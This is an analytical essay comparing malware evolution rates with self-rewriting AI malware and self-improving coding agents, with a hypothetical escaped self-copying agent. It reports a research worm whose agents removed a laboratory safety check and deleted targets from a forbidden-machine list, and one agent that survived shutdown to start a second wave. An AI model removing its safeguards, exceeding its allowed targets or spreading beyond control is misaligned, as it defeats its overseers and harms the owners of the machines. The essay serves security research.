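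Detector scores fell sharply between 2016 and 2017, recovered somewhat from 2019 to 2022 and fell again between 2023 and 2024. A detector frozen in 2014 did better on malware from 2020 than on malware from 2017, so its score is a poor measure of elapsed time.

Much of the loss probably came from new families replacing old ones. Of the 1,380 families in the collection, only ten appeared in every year up to 2024. Six of those ten had fairly stable features, while three changed markedly around 2017 and 2018. A detector trained only on the families of 2014 would have done poorly on the malware of 2024 even if no family had changed.

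The rate of ageing also depends on the detector. Haque, Kamol and colleagues (2025) report in *CITADEL* that a leading method, which keeps learning from newly labelled apps, scored 92.4% on a seven-year collection and 43% on a twelve-year one. Their own method scored 77.7% on the twelve-year collection. Both methods were tested on the same malware there, so the gap of almost 35 points reflects the design of the detectors.

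### Four decades of malware source code

Code size is a crude measure of whether malware gains new capabilities over decades. *The MalSource Dataset* (Calleja, Tapiador and Caballero, 2018) covers the source code of 456 samples written between 1975 and 2016. Until the mid-1990s, viruses and worms rarely had more than 1,000 lines. The 2007 version of ZeuS has 61,752, and SpyNet, a remote-control program from 2014, has 179,682.

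Calleja and colleagues describe malware code as growing by nearly an order of magnitude per decade, but their fitted trends are much slower. The number of lines grew by about 11% a year and the number of files by 14%, which is only 2.8-fold and 3.7-fold growth over ten years. Tenfold growth would require 26% a year. The larger figure may fairly describe the biggest programs, but small ones persisted alongside them. Dexter and Alina, which stole card details from shop tills in 2012 and 2013, had about 3,000 lines each.

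Part of the growth reflects a change in the kinds of malware people wrote. Viruses make up 318 of the 456 samples, and most of the early ones are short programs in assembly, a language close to the processor's own instructions. The large samples from 2007 onwards are typically botnets and remote-control programs, which need servers and web pages as well as the malware. Because the trend covers different kinds of program, it does not show that any one family grew at 11% a year.

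The study's estimates of development effort rise at the same 11% a year, but they are not independent evidence because they are calculated from lines of code using COCOMO, a standard formula for estimating person-months of work. The estimates are about one person-month for typical malware of the 1990s and hundreds for some later programs.

A newer collection shows no such growth. The 6,032 samples that Li and colleagues gathered from GitHub average 5,721 lines, compared with 6,567 in the older collection, and took an estimated 17.5 person-months each to develop, compared with 19.4. Most of them date from 2014 or later, whereas 61% of the older samples date from 1995 to 2005. If malware had grown by 11% a year, the newer programs would be more than twice as long as the older ones.

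Li and colleagues attribute the smaller size to better tools, as malware developers now use more compact languages such as Python, rely on ready-made packages and move complicated work to cloud servers. The source of the samples probably matters too, because GitHub holds many hobby projects, while some of the older collection came from underground forums. In *Exploring the connection between coding habits and cognitive styles in malware developers*, Vouvoutsis, Patsakis and Casino (2026) compared 658 leaked malware projects with 249 open-source programs and found that the malware was generally smaller and had less documentation. Size may no longer be a useful measure of what malware can do.

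### Copying instead of writing

The ZeuS updates in Lindorfer and colleagues' study came about two weeks apart on average and added 140 to 280 new lines each. At that rate, it would take between 8 and 17 years to write the 61,752 lines of the 2007 program. Someone who obtains the source code can copy all of it in a few minutes, so copying is the fastest way for a new program to acquire a large set of working functions.

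Calleja and colleagues searched their collection for passages that appeared in more than one program. Among the 115 projects that used C or C++, they confirmed 984 copied passages, which averaged 112 lines. The longest had more than 22,000. The copied code included routines for spreading, lists of common passwords, code for disabling antivirus software and polymorphic engines. About four in five passages appeared in only two files, so most copying was between particular programs rather than from a common stock.

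KINS, a banking trojan from 2011 with 89,460 lines, is a known relative of ZeuS. A search for shared code found 37 passages averaging 57 lines, or about 2,100 lines in total, only 2% of KINS. Either its developers rewrote nearly everything in the four years between the two programs, or the search missed much of the altered code.

Li and colleagues trace some copying over much longer periods. Parts of XOR-USB, the 2009 worm whose functions some later programs kept without renaming, appeared in botnet code in 2010, in other botnets in 2016 and in an attack tool in 2021, so parent and offspring were about 1, 7 and 12 years apart. Another lineage in their collection links 13 programs from 1997 to 2025. If they form a single chain, the average step took 2.3 years.

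These links need checking because Li and colleagues used Deckard, a tool that compares the structure of code and ignores names and values. When Calleja and colleagues used the same tool, 6,671 of its 7,655 matches (87%) turned out on inspection not to be copies. Li and colleagues acknowledge that false matches can distort their family histories. The XOR-USB cases are stronger than most because some of the function names survived.

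Programmers can also write the same short function independently, so in *A Study of Malicious Source Code Reuse*, Tereszkowski-Kaminski, Dash and Suarez-Tangil filter out common helper functions before they look for copies. Their dataset has more than 12 million functions from GitHub, underground forums and Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. They cite earlier work which found that the number of malware projects on GitHub doubled every three years, so malware writers have more and more code to copy.

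### Dridex before and after a police operation

The banking malware Dridex shows how a criminal operation reacts when the police intervene. Dapato, one of the samples in Lindorfer and colleagues' table, probably belongs to the same family. Microsoft's antivirus software labelled it Cridex, which *Marked for Disruption* (Ife, Shen and colleagues, 2021) treats as another name for Dridex. This link relies on antivirus names, which are often wrong. Lindorfer and colleagues followed the sample for 65 days from late February 2012 and saw 25 files, or one every two or three days. Consecutive versions were 89% similar.

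Ife and colleagues used records of downloads by 12 million users of Symantec's security software, sampled one day a week for a year from October 2015. Police had arrested one of Dridex's operators in August 2015. Between 9 October and 8 December, law enforcement agencies ran a sinkhole operation, which takes the domain names that infected computers contact and redirects them to servers the agencies control.

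The number of addresses and servers distributing Dridex rose throughout the operation and until the end of February 2016, then fell, and stabilised at a low level from August. Ife and colleagues suggest that the authorities may have redirected the servers that controlled infected machines but left alone the ones that delivered new copies. The arrest and earlier action by British police had also warned the operators, who may have moved or stepped up their activity in response. Nobody has established why the network shrank after February.

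Seizures and arrests had a quicker effect on Upatre, a program that installs other malware. In November 2015 Russian police arrested the operators of Dyre, a banking trojan that relied on Upatre for delivery, and Upatre's network activity fell over the following weeks. About five months after the arrests, Upatre's operators moved from email services to new addresses, many of them Russian and apparently generated by a program. On one day in April 2016, the researchers counted 139 addresses that followed the same pattern.

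Ife and colleagues also cite research that found most earlier takedowns had little effect after six weeks, although the effects lasted longer when the takedown included seizures. All these intervals describe the operators' servers, and the delivery records do not show whether the operators also changed the malware. A Dridex file that arrived from a new address in January 2016 could have contained the same code as one from October, and copies of that file would not inherit the address that delivered it.

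### Evolution or product development

It is disputed whether any of this counts as evolution. Iliopoulos and colleagues argued that malware could evolve without human help, but they did not think it was already evolving as living things do. As far as they knew, people had designed all of the more than 700,000 malicious programs that appeared in 2007. Viruses already copied themselves and faced selection from antivirus software, so they lacked only variation in what the copies could do.

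They answered sceptics who thought evolution would take too long by citing the *E. coli* experiment and a 36-year experiment in which lizards developed new valves in their gut. They also expected selection on computer viruses to be stronger than in nature. Random changes to machine code would still break most programs, but adding a piece of code that already works is more likely to leave the rest running.

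Malware authors already combine working pieces by hand, much as product developers do. A programmer purposely adds a function, tests it and can remove it the same day. The programmer can also take code from an unrelated family or from a worm that stopped spreading years ago, which an animal cannot do with its genes. Lindorfer and colleagues describe malware as an industry with paid specialists. Russian forums advertised jobs for developers of packing tools at $2,000 to $5,000 a month, and a plugin that targeted a single website could be worth $2,000. Vouvoutsis and colleagues draw on theories of crime in which offenders weigh the likely gain against effort and risk.

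Planned changes do not by themselves rule out evolution, since Godfrey-Smith's conditions do not require random variation. Borrowing code between families does not rule it out either, since bacteria also exchange genes. It is harder to say which things are reproducing. The copies on victims' computers may multiply within minutes or hours, but they pass on almost no useful variation. The code bases do pass on useful variation when one programmer builds on another's work, but the XOR-USB and KINS cases suggest that this can take years. Nobody has observed a population that multiplies as fast as the copies and also passes on useful variation as the code bases do.

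*Malware "Ecology" Viewed as Ecological Succession* (2014) compares the history of malware to ecological succession, in which one community of species replaces another as conditions change, as when shrubs and then trees take over an abandoned field. The paper attributes changes in malware to outside disturbances, competition between malicious programs and the response of antivirus software. This account fits the decline of viruses and the short lives of most Android families without requiring any family to improve.

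If code bases are what reproduce, selection between them should favour the ones that work best. The evidence for this is weak. ZeuS and Mirai were both successful and have many descendants, but the source code of both had leaked. Another program could infect more computers than either and leave no descendants if its author never shared the code.

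## Malware that rewrites itself with a language model

The engines in older viruses followed rules that their authors had written, so they could disguise a program but not give it a new ability. A language model can do both. Suppose Teasel sends its source code to a language model every night to be rewritten. On Monday the model might rename the variables and reorder the functions, which produces a new variant. On Tuesday it might add support for another browser, which produces a new version that no person wrote. On Wednesday it might leave out the line that sends the stolen passwords to the author. Teasel would still run, but Thursday's rewrite would start from the broken program.

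Malware that rewrites itself with a language model and also copies itself could reproduce as fast as a virus while gaining the kind of useful changes that have so far come from programmers. Since 2025, security researchers have documented malware with parts of this design.

### An hourly rewrite

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes PROMPTFLUX, which Google discovered in early June 2025. It is a dropper, a program that installs other malware, and is written as a script, so a model can rewrite it without a compiler. One version periodically requests code that would help it avoid antivirus software from Google's Gemini model. Its author had disabled the function that would install the new code, but the program still logged Gemini's replies.

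Another form sends Gemini an hourly request to rewrite the entire program while keeping the decoy installer, the Gemini access key, and the instructions for requesting the next rewrite.

Google concluded that PROMPTFLUX was still in development or testing. It could not yet break into a victim's network or device, some features were unfinished, and the code limited the number of requests to Gemini. Google disabled the assets behind it.

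In the hourly design, each rewrite starts from the current code, so changes would carry over. PROMPTFLUX also tried to copy itself to USB drives and shared network folders, and those copies would presumably contain the latest rewrite. But the prompt is only for disguising the code, so the program's lineages would mostly inherit differences in appearance, as those of the metamorphic virus Evol did, and any change in function would be accidental.

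Accidents could be frequent, because a model's rewrite may not work. If 99% of PROMPTFLUX's hourly rewrites worked and each one replaced the last, 79% of infected computers would still have a working program after a day, and 18% after a week. If 95% worked, the share would fall to 29% after a day and almost zero after a week. Arctic Wolf, a security company, found AI-written malware samples that could not run, and suggests that attackers keep refining a model's output until it works. Nobody does this for PROMPTFLUX between rewrites.

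The interval between rewrites is not a generation time, and neither is the interval between the updates that Lindorfer and colleagues recorded. A computer infected for a week would go through 168 rewrites even if nobody plugged in a USB drive that the malware could copy itself to.

A copy inherits only the means of reaching Gemini, not the ability to rewrite itself. The program requests the latest stable release of the model, so a better release would improve every copy's rewrites at once and give none an advantage over the others. Google could also stop every copy that shared a key by disabling that key.

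The same report describes PROMPTSTEAL, which a Russian state-backed group used against Ukraine. It was the first malware that Google had seen querying a language model in a live operation. PROMPTSTEAL uses an open-weight model to write short commands that collect documents and information about the computer. It runs the commands and sends off the results, but it does not change its own code. Newer samples added disguises and a different way of communicating with the attackers, presumably because the developers kept working on it.

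### Choosing from a menu

Malware usually gets its orders from a server that criminals control. *The Closed Quorum* (Fetterman, 2026) describes a Windows program that gets them from commercial language models instead. Talos, the Cisco security research group where Fetterman works, named the program CLOSEDQUORUM. It is designed to steal passwords and cryptocurrency wallets.

The program asks up to four models, from DeepSeek, Qwen, Mistral and Google, to vote on the next step, and selects the option with the most votes. Decipher's *Researchers Find Windows Malware With Autonomous C2 Functionality* (2026) lists the options as stealing data, injecting code into another program, making the infection permanent and "move", which presumably means spreading to other machines. The sample Talos analysed has no code for "move". If none of the models gives a usable answer, the program waits and tries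 again.

Reports differ on how much the models contribute. According to Decipher, the injection option involves generating malicious code. Capstone Technologies Group's *CLOSEDQUORUM and CAIRN Mark the First Reported Autonomous AI C2 Implant*, an IT company's summary of the Talos report, describes the models as writing no new code and only choosing an option and its settings. In both accounts, the malware's author fixed the list of options in advance. This makes it harder for a model to break the program but also prevents the program from gaining an ability the author did not plan.

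The votes can still make two identical files behave differently. With three working options, ten rounds of voting allow 3¹⁰, or 59,049, different sequences of actions, but a company that counts hashes would record only one sample. None of this variation is inherited, because the sample cannot copy itself and the votes do not alter its code. A round lasts as long as the models take to answer in turn, plus any pause, so its length would measure how often the program acts, not how often it reproduces.

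Talos has not confirmed any use of CLOSEDQUORUM against real victims. The public sample contains placeholders instead of the keys to the models, so Fetterman worked out the voting system from the code without seeing it run from start to finish. The developer appears to have a criminal background, since traces in the file led Talos to forum posts about payment-card fraud.

### A worm that plans its own attacks

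An ordinary worm carries a fixed set of attacks, so patching the flaws it uses stops it. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a worm that works out a different attack for each machine. The researchers built it by putting a scaffold around an open-weight language model small enough to run on a single graphics processor (GPU), without changing the model's weights. The model examines each machine for a weakness and writes code to exploit it.

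The worm ran 15 times in an isolated network of 33 virtual machines, for seven days each time and without human help. On average, it gained administrator control of 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4. Three machines had flaws that became public only after the model's training data ended. The worm consulted public information about these flaws and took full control in 41 of 67 attempts.

Only 44% of attempts to take control of a machine succeeded, and malformed code from the model caused about two-thirds of the failures at this stage. But the attack code is separate from the worm's own program, so a mistake makes only one attempt fail, and another copy can try the same machine later, whereas a mistake in PROMPTFLUX's hourly rewrite of its own code could permanently end that lineage.

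Copying was more reliable because it depended less on the model. The model kept making syntax errors when it handled installation itself, so the researchers wrote fixed tools that package the worm's code and launch the new copy. Using these tools, and the model when an installation failed, the worm copied itself to 88% of the machines it had taken over.

### What a new copy receives

Guan and colleagues withhold some details to avoid helping criminals, but they describe the main things that pass between machines.

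| What passes on | Which copies get it | Whether it changes during the spread |
|---|---|---|
| The worm's code | Every new copy, from its parent | Only if an agent edits it |
| Knowledge of which targets remain | Every new copy, from its parent | Yes, as the worm takes over machines |
| Passwords found on infected machines | All running copies, through a shared store | Yes, as copies find more |
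| The language model | Copies on machines with a suitable GPU | No |

The worm also writes notes about each machine and each suspected weakness, as well as attack code for particular targets. The researchers do not describe new copies receiving either, so the worm's most inventive output seems to stay with the copy that wrote it.

Most of what the worm learns and shares is passwords. A password may let a copy enter a machine that it otherwise could not, but every running copy gets the password, so no line of copies gains an advantage over another. Most of these passwords would also be useless on a different organisation's network.

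In one run, which the researchers left out of their main results, they had mistakenly packaged a file of administrators' passwords with the worm's code. The agents found and shared the passwords, which helped them spread rapidly. After 80 hours the researchers shut down the agents but missed one, which still had the passwords, shared them with its new copies and started a second wave. Unlike the survivors of a signature in the Teasel example, this agent had something useful to pass on. However, its advantage came from the researchers' mistake and not from anything the worm had worked out.

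In the main experiments, the 20.4 copies per run were copies of the scaffold alone, without the language model. The researchers ran the model for all the copies on a shared pool of GPUs so that they could run several networks at once, and each copy sent its requests back through its parent and earlier ancestors to the first machine. In a separate test, the researchers gave the worm administrator access to machines with GPUs, and it set up both a working copy and a local model in 22 of 32 attempts.

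The worm sometimes edited its own code without being told to. A safety check meant to keep it from running outside the laboratory wrongly stopped new copies from starting on two operating systems. Several times in early experiments, the parent copy read the error message, found the check in the new copy's code and removed it, and the new copy then ran. In other cases, an agent removed the machine it planned to attack from a list of forbidden machines. Separate barriers outside the agents' reach kept the worm inside the laboratory.

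Removing the check comes closest to the kind of change that evolution needs. It altered what the program could do and helped it reproduce, and no person wrote it. Later copies would presumably inherit the edit, because each copy packages the worm's code for the next, but Guan and colleagues do not report whether any did. They mention such edits as anecdotes and do not count them across the roughly 306 copies from the 15 main runs, so the rate of such heritable changes is still unknown. They also blocked the original agent from modifying its own code, so only its descendants' copies could be edited this way.

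### How long a generation took

The Toronto worm's longest chain of copies averaged 5.1 generations in seven days, so each generation took at most 33 hours on average. That upper limit is about 37 times the 54 minutes in the test by Air and colleagues, which used prepared machines. The worm had to break into each machine itself, which took hundreds of requests to the model per target.

The true generation time could be longer than 33 hours, because the longest chain tends to contain the quickest steps. If the first machine launched one copy after a day and another after six days, the average interval would be three and a half days, yet the longest chain might include only the first copy. The seven-day cut-off shortens the average, because it excludes any copies that would have appeared later. Guan and colleagues recorded when each copy started and which copy launched it, so they could calculate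 the average directly.

Growth was roughly linear at first and then slowed as only the difficult machines remained. If every copy had produced new ones at a steady rate, the number of copies would have grown exponentially. It did not, possibly because all the copies in a run shared GPU capacity for only about ten requests at a time, so each new copy left less for the others. A worm that added a GPU with every few infections might avoid this limit. In both cases, generation time would depend on the hardware the worm could reach as well as on its code.

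### Alarm and doubt

Of PROMPTFLUX and PROMPTSTEAL, only PROMPTFLUX had a design that could be called self-evolving, and it was still in testing when Google published its findings about it. *Google warns that a new era of self-evolving, AI-driven malware has begun* (2025), which the technology news site SiliconANGLE ran the same day, reported that attackers were now deploying AI-enabled malware in active operations. That was true of PROMPTSTEAL, and Google had written much the same.

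Counts of real infections support the doubters. Unit 42's *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026), from the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, covers 405 malware samples that involve AI. Only 12 of them, or 3%, had turned up on computers running the company's protection software. Most of the rest were proofs of concept, security tests and researchers' submissions. The collection also includes malware that only imitates an AI brand, so some of the 12 may not rewrite themselves. However, the count leaves out any infections on computers the company doesn't protect.

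The security company Recorded Future likewise concludes that most AI malware is at an early stage and still depends heavily on people. In *AI malware*, from the security company Expel, the researcher Marcus Hutchins says that using WormGPT, a widely publicised criminal chatbot, "is like trying to paint your house with a toothbrush." Expel adds that, for now, AI-written malware is often easier to detect than people expect.

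These judgments concern what criminals were using, and that has been changing. In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that AI was making attackers more productive at research, deception and malware development. Its next update, in May, described a shift towards industrial-scale use. Attackers who write malware with AI could release new versions faster even if no program ever rewrites itself, though people would still decide which changes to keep.

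The Toronto experiment is harder to dismiss as hype, but its conditions favoured the worm. Every machine had at least one exploitable weakness, none ran antivirus software, and each could reach all the others. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) treats the results as stronger evidence of a worm's ability to adapt than of its ability to operate unnoticed. It also notes that patching, isolating machines and cancelling stolen passwords would still interrupt the worm's spread.

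Guan and colleagues recommend similar defences. They attribute the worm's frequent coding errors to its small model and expect better models to make fewer. The worm took about five days to reach half the network, which gives defenders more time than a worm that replays fixed attacks would. They expect that time to shrink as models and hardware improve.

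## Which malware tempo matches inherited change in AI agents

The Toronto worm sometimes edited its own code, but nobody counted how often, so it gives no rate of inherited change for AI agents. Several malware rates could be used instead, but each suits only agent changes that resemble the malware changes it measures. The first section's three questions, about inheritance, effect and cause, help to find the right match.

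### Matching the changes

A hypothetical agent called Bramble consists of an open-weight model, a prompt, a folder of tools and a file of notes. It copies all of these to each new machine.

Suppose Bramble gives each copy a random folder name and writes a new identification number into the settings file. The folder name doesn't affect any hash, but the number changes the settings file's hash, so a company that counts hashes could log a new sample for every copy. Like the random bytes at the end of Cerber's files, the number doesn't change what the program can do, whether or not the next copy keeps it.

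Suppose Bramble rewords its prompt for each copy but keeps the instructions the same, much as a polymorphic virus changes its decryptor but not the code it decrypts. If Bramble always rewords one master prompt, the parent's wording has no influence on the copy's, so the wording's heritability in the breeder's equation is zero. If it rewords its parent's prompt instead, small differences build up from copy to copy, as they did in the metamorphic virus Evol.

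The resemblance is limited because a decryptor's form has no effect on the virus body it unscrambles, whereas a prompt's wording can change what a model does. In *Do Self-Evolving Skills Generalize to Held-Out Tasks?*, Piao, Wang and Chen (2026) studied skills, which are instructions or code that an agent writes for itself and loads before later tasks. In one run, an instruction to create summary files when a task required them became an instruction to create them for every task. Success rose by 5 percentage points on the practice tasks and fell by 5 on new ones. A rewording meant to preserve the content could go wrong in the same way.

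Wording can also drift in a consistent direction without selection, because language models have built-in tendencies. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by Vallinder and Hughes in which agents played a giving game over ten generations. The best half survived each round and advised the newcomers. Cooperation rose among agents built on one model and fell among agents built on another, but the design could not show whether selection or the models' own tendencies caused these changes. The market study therefore adds a neutral condition without selection. Anyone who finds that Bramble's prompts have changed over 100 copies would need the same control to tell whether selection was responsible.

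A new malware version corresponds to an edit to an agent's scaffold, tools or memory that changes how often the agent succeeds and is passed on to later copies. If Bramble adds a tool for reading long files and its copies receive the tool, the change is inherited and functional, like Teasel's cookie-stealing function. A tool that Bramble writes for one task and then deletes does not count, because later copies don't inherit it.

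Rebuilding a malware code base is closest to retraining or replacing an agent's weights. Retraining needs far more computing power than editing a file, but replacing the weights can be as easy as downloading another open-weight model, much as criminals took over the leaked ZeuS code. Adapters, small sets of extra weights that sit on top of an unchanged model, fall between editing a file and changing the model's own weights. *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (2026) stores an agent's lessons as adapters, which Bramble could pass on as easily as notes.

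Each of Hintze's tiny models trains new weights and passes them on to its offspring. The simplest models copied themselves too well to show whether selection could improve them, so Hintze built a deliberately poor copier whose program had places where an error would change the model gradually instead of killing it. Large models do not yet offer a comparable case, because no agent in the experiments below trains its own successor.

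| Change in malware | Closest change in an agent | Do later copies inherit it? | Does it alter ability or survival? | What produces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New hash | New identifier or trivial setting | Sometimes | Hardly ever | Each copy, or a script |
| Redrawn decryptor | Reworded prompt with the same instructions | Only if each copy rewords its parent's text | It may hide the agent, and can change behaviour by accident | Each copy |
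| New version | Lasting edit to scaffold, tools or memory | Yes | Yes | An edit that the agent or its developer keeps |
| Rebuilt code base | Retrained or replaced weights | Yes | Yes, often across all tasks | A training run or a download |

### Agents that keep their own edits

Several research groups have built agents that edit their own scaffolds and keep some of the changes. These agents do not spread to other machines, but the groups recorded what each version inherited and how long each edit took.

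*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) started with one simple coding agent. It used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose weights stayed fixed, and had one tool for running commands and another for viewing or overwriting whole files. In each round, the system picked a parent from an archive of agents, favouring high scorers with few offspring. A second model read the records of a task the parent had failed and proposed one improvement, which the parent wrote into a copy of its own code. The system then tested the new agent on SWE-bench, a collection of real faults in open-source software for agents to repair.

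The run took about two weeks, cost about $22,000 and produced 80 new agents, or one every 4.2 hours. Only 51% of them could still edit code, and the system discarded the rest. The best agent solved 50% of the test tasks, compared with 20% for the first. Its ancestors from rounds 4 and 56 scored lower than their parents.

These agents inherited ordinary code. One edit let the viewing tool show selected lines of a file. A later edit made the agent swap one exact passage for another instead of overwriting the whole file. The records show the descent directly, because the later edit started from a file with the short hash 16ae521, the same hash as the file the earlier edit produced. A further edit let the agent try again whenever its answer was empty or changed only test files, up to three attempts in total. A small edit to a setting like this limit is not always trivial, since raising it to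 five would change one character of the code but could affect every task.

The improved scaffold also worked with other weights. With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first agent solved 19% of SWE-bench tasks, no better than with the old model, while the evolved agent solved 59.5%. But on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, an agent evolved with one model beat the starting agent by only 1.2 or 1.3 points when the researchers switched to two other models.

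A successor, *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), gives a clearer count of the edits that survived. It describes AIDE², a system that rewrites an agent that does research engineering, such as training a model to meet a target. AIDE² gave each rewrite the same budget and graded it on data the agent could not see. It kept a rewrite only if the grade beat the best so far, and the next rewrite started from the kept version.

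In eight days AIDE² tried 99 rewrites, about one every two hours, and kept seven, an average of one inherited improvement every 27 hours. The gaps between kept rewrites ranged from two to 22 attempts, or about 4 to 43 hours at a steady pace. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, past the 0.749 of an agent that people had developed over two years. Two more runs kept only two and four rewrites.

The final agent had inherited a new way to divide its effort between new ideas and refinements, and a way to summarise its history that shortened its prompts to as little as a fiftieth of their former length. It had also inherited a rule meant to stop it choosing a solution that had scored well by luck. When the researchers replayed the rule over later runs, it never changed which solution the agent chose. Later versions would inherit this rule along with the useful code.

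In AIDE², the agent that wrote the rewrites had been developed by people over two years and stayed the same throughout. When Srikanth and colleagues replaced it with an evolved agent, three runs of 50 steps ended at an average grade of 0.780, against 0.782 for the original editor, so inherited improvements did not clearly speed up later ones. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, by contrast, each agent edits itself. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) extended that design in *Hyperagents* so that agents could also rewrite the procedure that produces their edits. They report that improvements to that procedure carried over to new kinds of task, but say they have not established self-accelerating progress.

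Two other systems show how much the pace depends on the method. In *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), an agent compares its failures on several tasks, or its own attempt with one from another lineage, before editing itself. In *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026), the process uses no test tasks. The agent writes seven separate edits to the same parent, reads the code to see which ones fit together, and builds a single descendant from those. Automatic checks confirm only that the descendant runs properly.

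| Study | Length of run | New versions tried | Hours per version | Score before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, SWE-bench | About two weeks | 80 | 4.2 | 20% to 50% |
| Srikanth and colleagues, research tasks | 8 days | 99 | 1.9 | 0.703 to 0.778 |
| Liu and colleagues, SWE-bench | 96 hours | 24 | 4.0 | 68.3% to 78.3% |
| Liu and colleagues, Polyglot | 40 hours | 24 | 1.7 | 50.8% to 93.2% |
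| Ren and colleagues, SWE-bench Pro | 4.9 hours (average) | 10 | 0.5 | 60.0% to 85.6% |

The scores come from different tasks and models, so they can't be used to rank the methods. The running times are more comparable, and they suggest that testing takes up much of the time. The version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that Ren and colleagues ran alongside their own system took 43 hours and 810 task attempts.

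### Six improvements in 360 generations

Suppose 1,000 copies of Bramble are running. Every six hours, each one copies itself once on average and then shuts down, so the population stays at 1,000 and the generation time is six hours. Each new copy gets a reworded prompt. Every 14 days, about the interval between the ZeuS updates that Lindorfer and colleagues recorded, Bramble's line keeps one improvement to the scaffold.

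The population then produces 4,000 new prompt files a day, or 360,000 in 90 days. A copy of Bramble running on day 90 has 360 generations of ancestors and has inherited about six improvements (90 / 14 is 6.4), or one every 56 generations. A company that counts hashes would see 4,000 new files a day even if Bramble had never improved.

The copying interval still matters because it affects how quickly an improvement spreads. If an improvement arises in one agent and lets it make 10% more copies per generation than the others, its descendants need about 72 generations, or 18 days, to make up half the population. By then the next improvement has appeared, perhaps in a different line. Copying every hour would cut the 18 days to three. If all the agents shared improvements through a common store, as the Toronto worm's copies shared passwords, the copying interval would hardly matter.

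The result depends even more on the 14-day figure. At AIDE²'s pace of one improvement every 27 hours, Bramble would inherit about 79 improvements in 90 days. In the one run that Ren and colleagues analysed in detail, the agent kept five of ten attempted updates, roughly one an hour at their average speed. At that pace, Bramble would gain about six improvements per generation, so it would improve faster than it copied itself.

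That pace is unlikely to last for 90 days. In the same run, the first update raised the score from 60% to 81.7%, and the next four together added five points. Two of the five updates made the agent worse, but the process kept them because they passed the checks. Counting kept updates therefore overstates how often an agent improves.

### The case for the version interval

Among the rates malware researchers have measured, the interval between versions is the strongest candidate for a benchmark of inherited change in AI agents. Versions appear often enough to measure, later copies inherit their changes, and selection can favor changes that help the program spread or survive. New hashes and regenerated decryptors appear faster but mostly alter the program's appearance. New code bases bring larger changes, but so rarely that several years of data might contain only one or two.

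The fit is also good in practice. The self-editing agents made the same kinds of changes that malware authors make, such as new tools, better error handling and repairs to faulty code. Analysts can reconstruct both kinds of history by comparing code. Both also have the problem of mixed ancestry, since Liu and colleagues let one line of agents borrow from another, as Capsaicin borrowed from Mirai.

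*Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, a theoretical comparison of ways AI systems might evolve, supports this choice. It translates the biological term "generation" into AI terms as one cycle of improving a model or agent, which is a version interval rather than a copying interval.

However, that cycle is not the time between copies, so using 14 days as Bramble's generation time would make its spread look 56 times slower than it is.

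### Hours instead of weeks

The version interval is limited as a benchmark because people set it. ZeuS changed about every two weeks because its developers worked at that speed and had reasons to release updates then. An agent that edits itself doesn't have to wait for a developer, and coding agents now finish in hours work that used to take people days.

In AIDE², eight days of automated rewriting matched or beat two years of human development on four sets of tasks not used in the run. Two years is about 91 times as long as eight days. If the ZeuS developers had worked that much faster, their two-week interval would have shrunk to under four hours, less than one of Bramble's generations.

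That ratio overstates the machine's advantage. AIDE² began with a stripped-down version of an agent that people had already designed, and the product of the two years' work wrote the rewrites. People also chose the tasks and supplied the scoring, and a commercial product has to meet demands that a test score does not cover. Srikanth and colleagues say their evolved agents are complex and that it is unclear which parts matter. The human interval is probably much too long an estimate for an agent with good hardware, but nobody can say by what factor.

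Hardware would greatly affect how quickly an agent could produce new versions on ordinary computers. Liu and colleagues ran a fairly small open-weight model on eight powerful GPUs, and each new version on SWE-bench took four hours. On one such GPU it might take about 32 hours, if the time grows in proportion, and a household computer would be slower still.

An escaped agent would also lack a marked set of test tasks. It could write its own, or judge edits by reading the code, as Ren's agent does. Reading the code needs some safeguard against broken programs. Without the automatic checks, the agent's average score after the run was 59.4%, slightly below its starting score. In the run the researchers examined closely, one of the first seven trial edits scored 3.3%.

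Test tasks can also be misleading. In Ren and colleagues' comparison, the Darwin Gödel Machine gained 26.7 points on the tasks that guided its edits but lost 0.7 and 1.3 points on two other sets. Ren's system, which had used no test tasks, gained 9.3 and 5.3 points on those two sets. An agent might therefore edit itself every few hours and gain little in the environments where it has to survive. Malware authors have an advantage because they learn from real infections whether a change works.

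### Lessons that every copy receives

Another argument is that the copying interval is the right measure for agents, even though it is the wrong one for viruses. A virus learns nothing before it copies itself, but Bramble could write down what worked on each machine and give the notes to its copy. If the notes help, every copy inherits a useful change, and 360 generations could bring 360 improvements.

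Some experiments suggest that such notes can help a lot:

- *MUSE-Autoskill* (2026) reports that an agent with skills it had written itself scored 85.2% on the tasks that those skills covered, compared with 74.9% without skills and 81.2% with skills that people had written.
- In *Don't Forget What You Just Learned*, lessons from just three tasks raised success on a stream of 165 questions from 36.4% to 52.7%.
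- *Multimodal Filesystem Memory For Long-Horizon Embodied Agents* (2026) comes closest to inheritance. New agents in a game world received none, some or all of an earlier agent's memory, and those that received more solved more tasks in fewer steps.

*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* supports this with a model of a population that has to adjust after its surroundings change. With selection alone, this can take arbitrarily long if the best behaviour starts out rare. If individuals also learn and pass on what they have learned, the initial rarity no longer matters. Agents that also produce several variants and keep the best adapt faster still, provided that learning is effective enough. Even in the most favourable case, the gain grows only with the logarithm of the number of variants, so going from 10 variants to 1,000 triples it. If the agents judge variants by the wrong measure, producing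 more of them just makes the agents adopt the wrong behaviour sooner.

Selection can spread useful notes without anyone knowing which ones they are. Suppose a rare note gives its owner 5% more copies per generation. In a steady population, the owner's line has about a 9% chance of lasting if the number of copies each agent leaves varies at random, since most new lines die out by chance. The 1,000 Brambles make 56,000 copies in 14 days. If one copy in 5,000 acquired a note this good, about one useful note would take hold every 14 days, the same rate as the scaffold improvements in the example.

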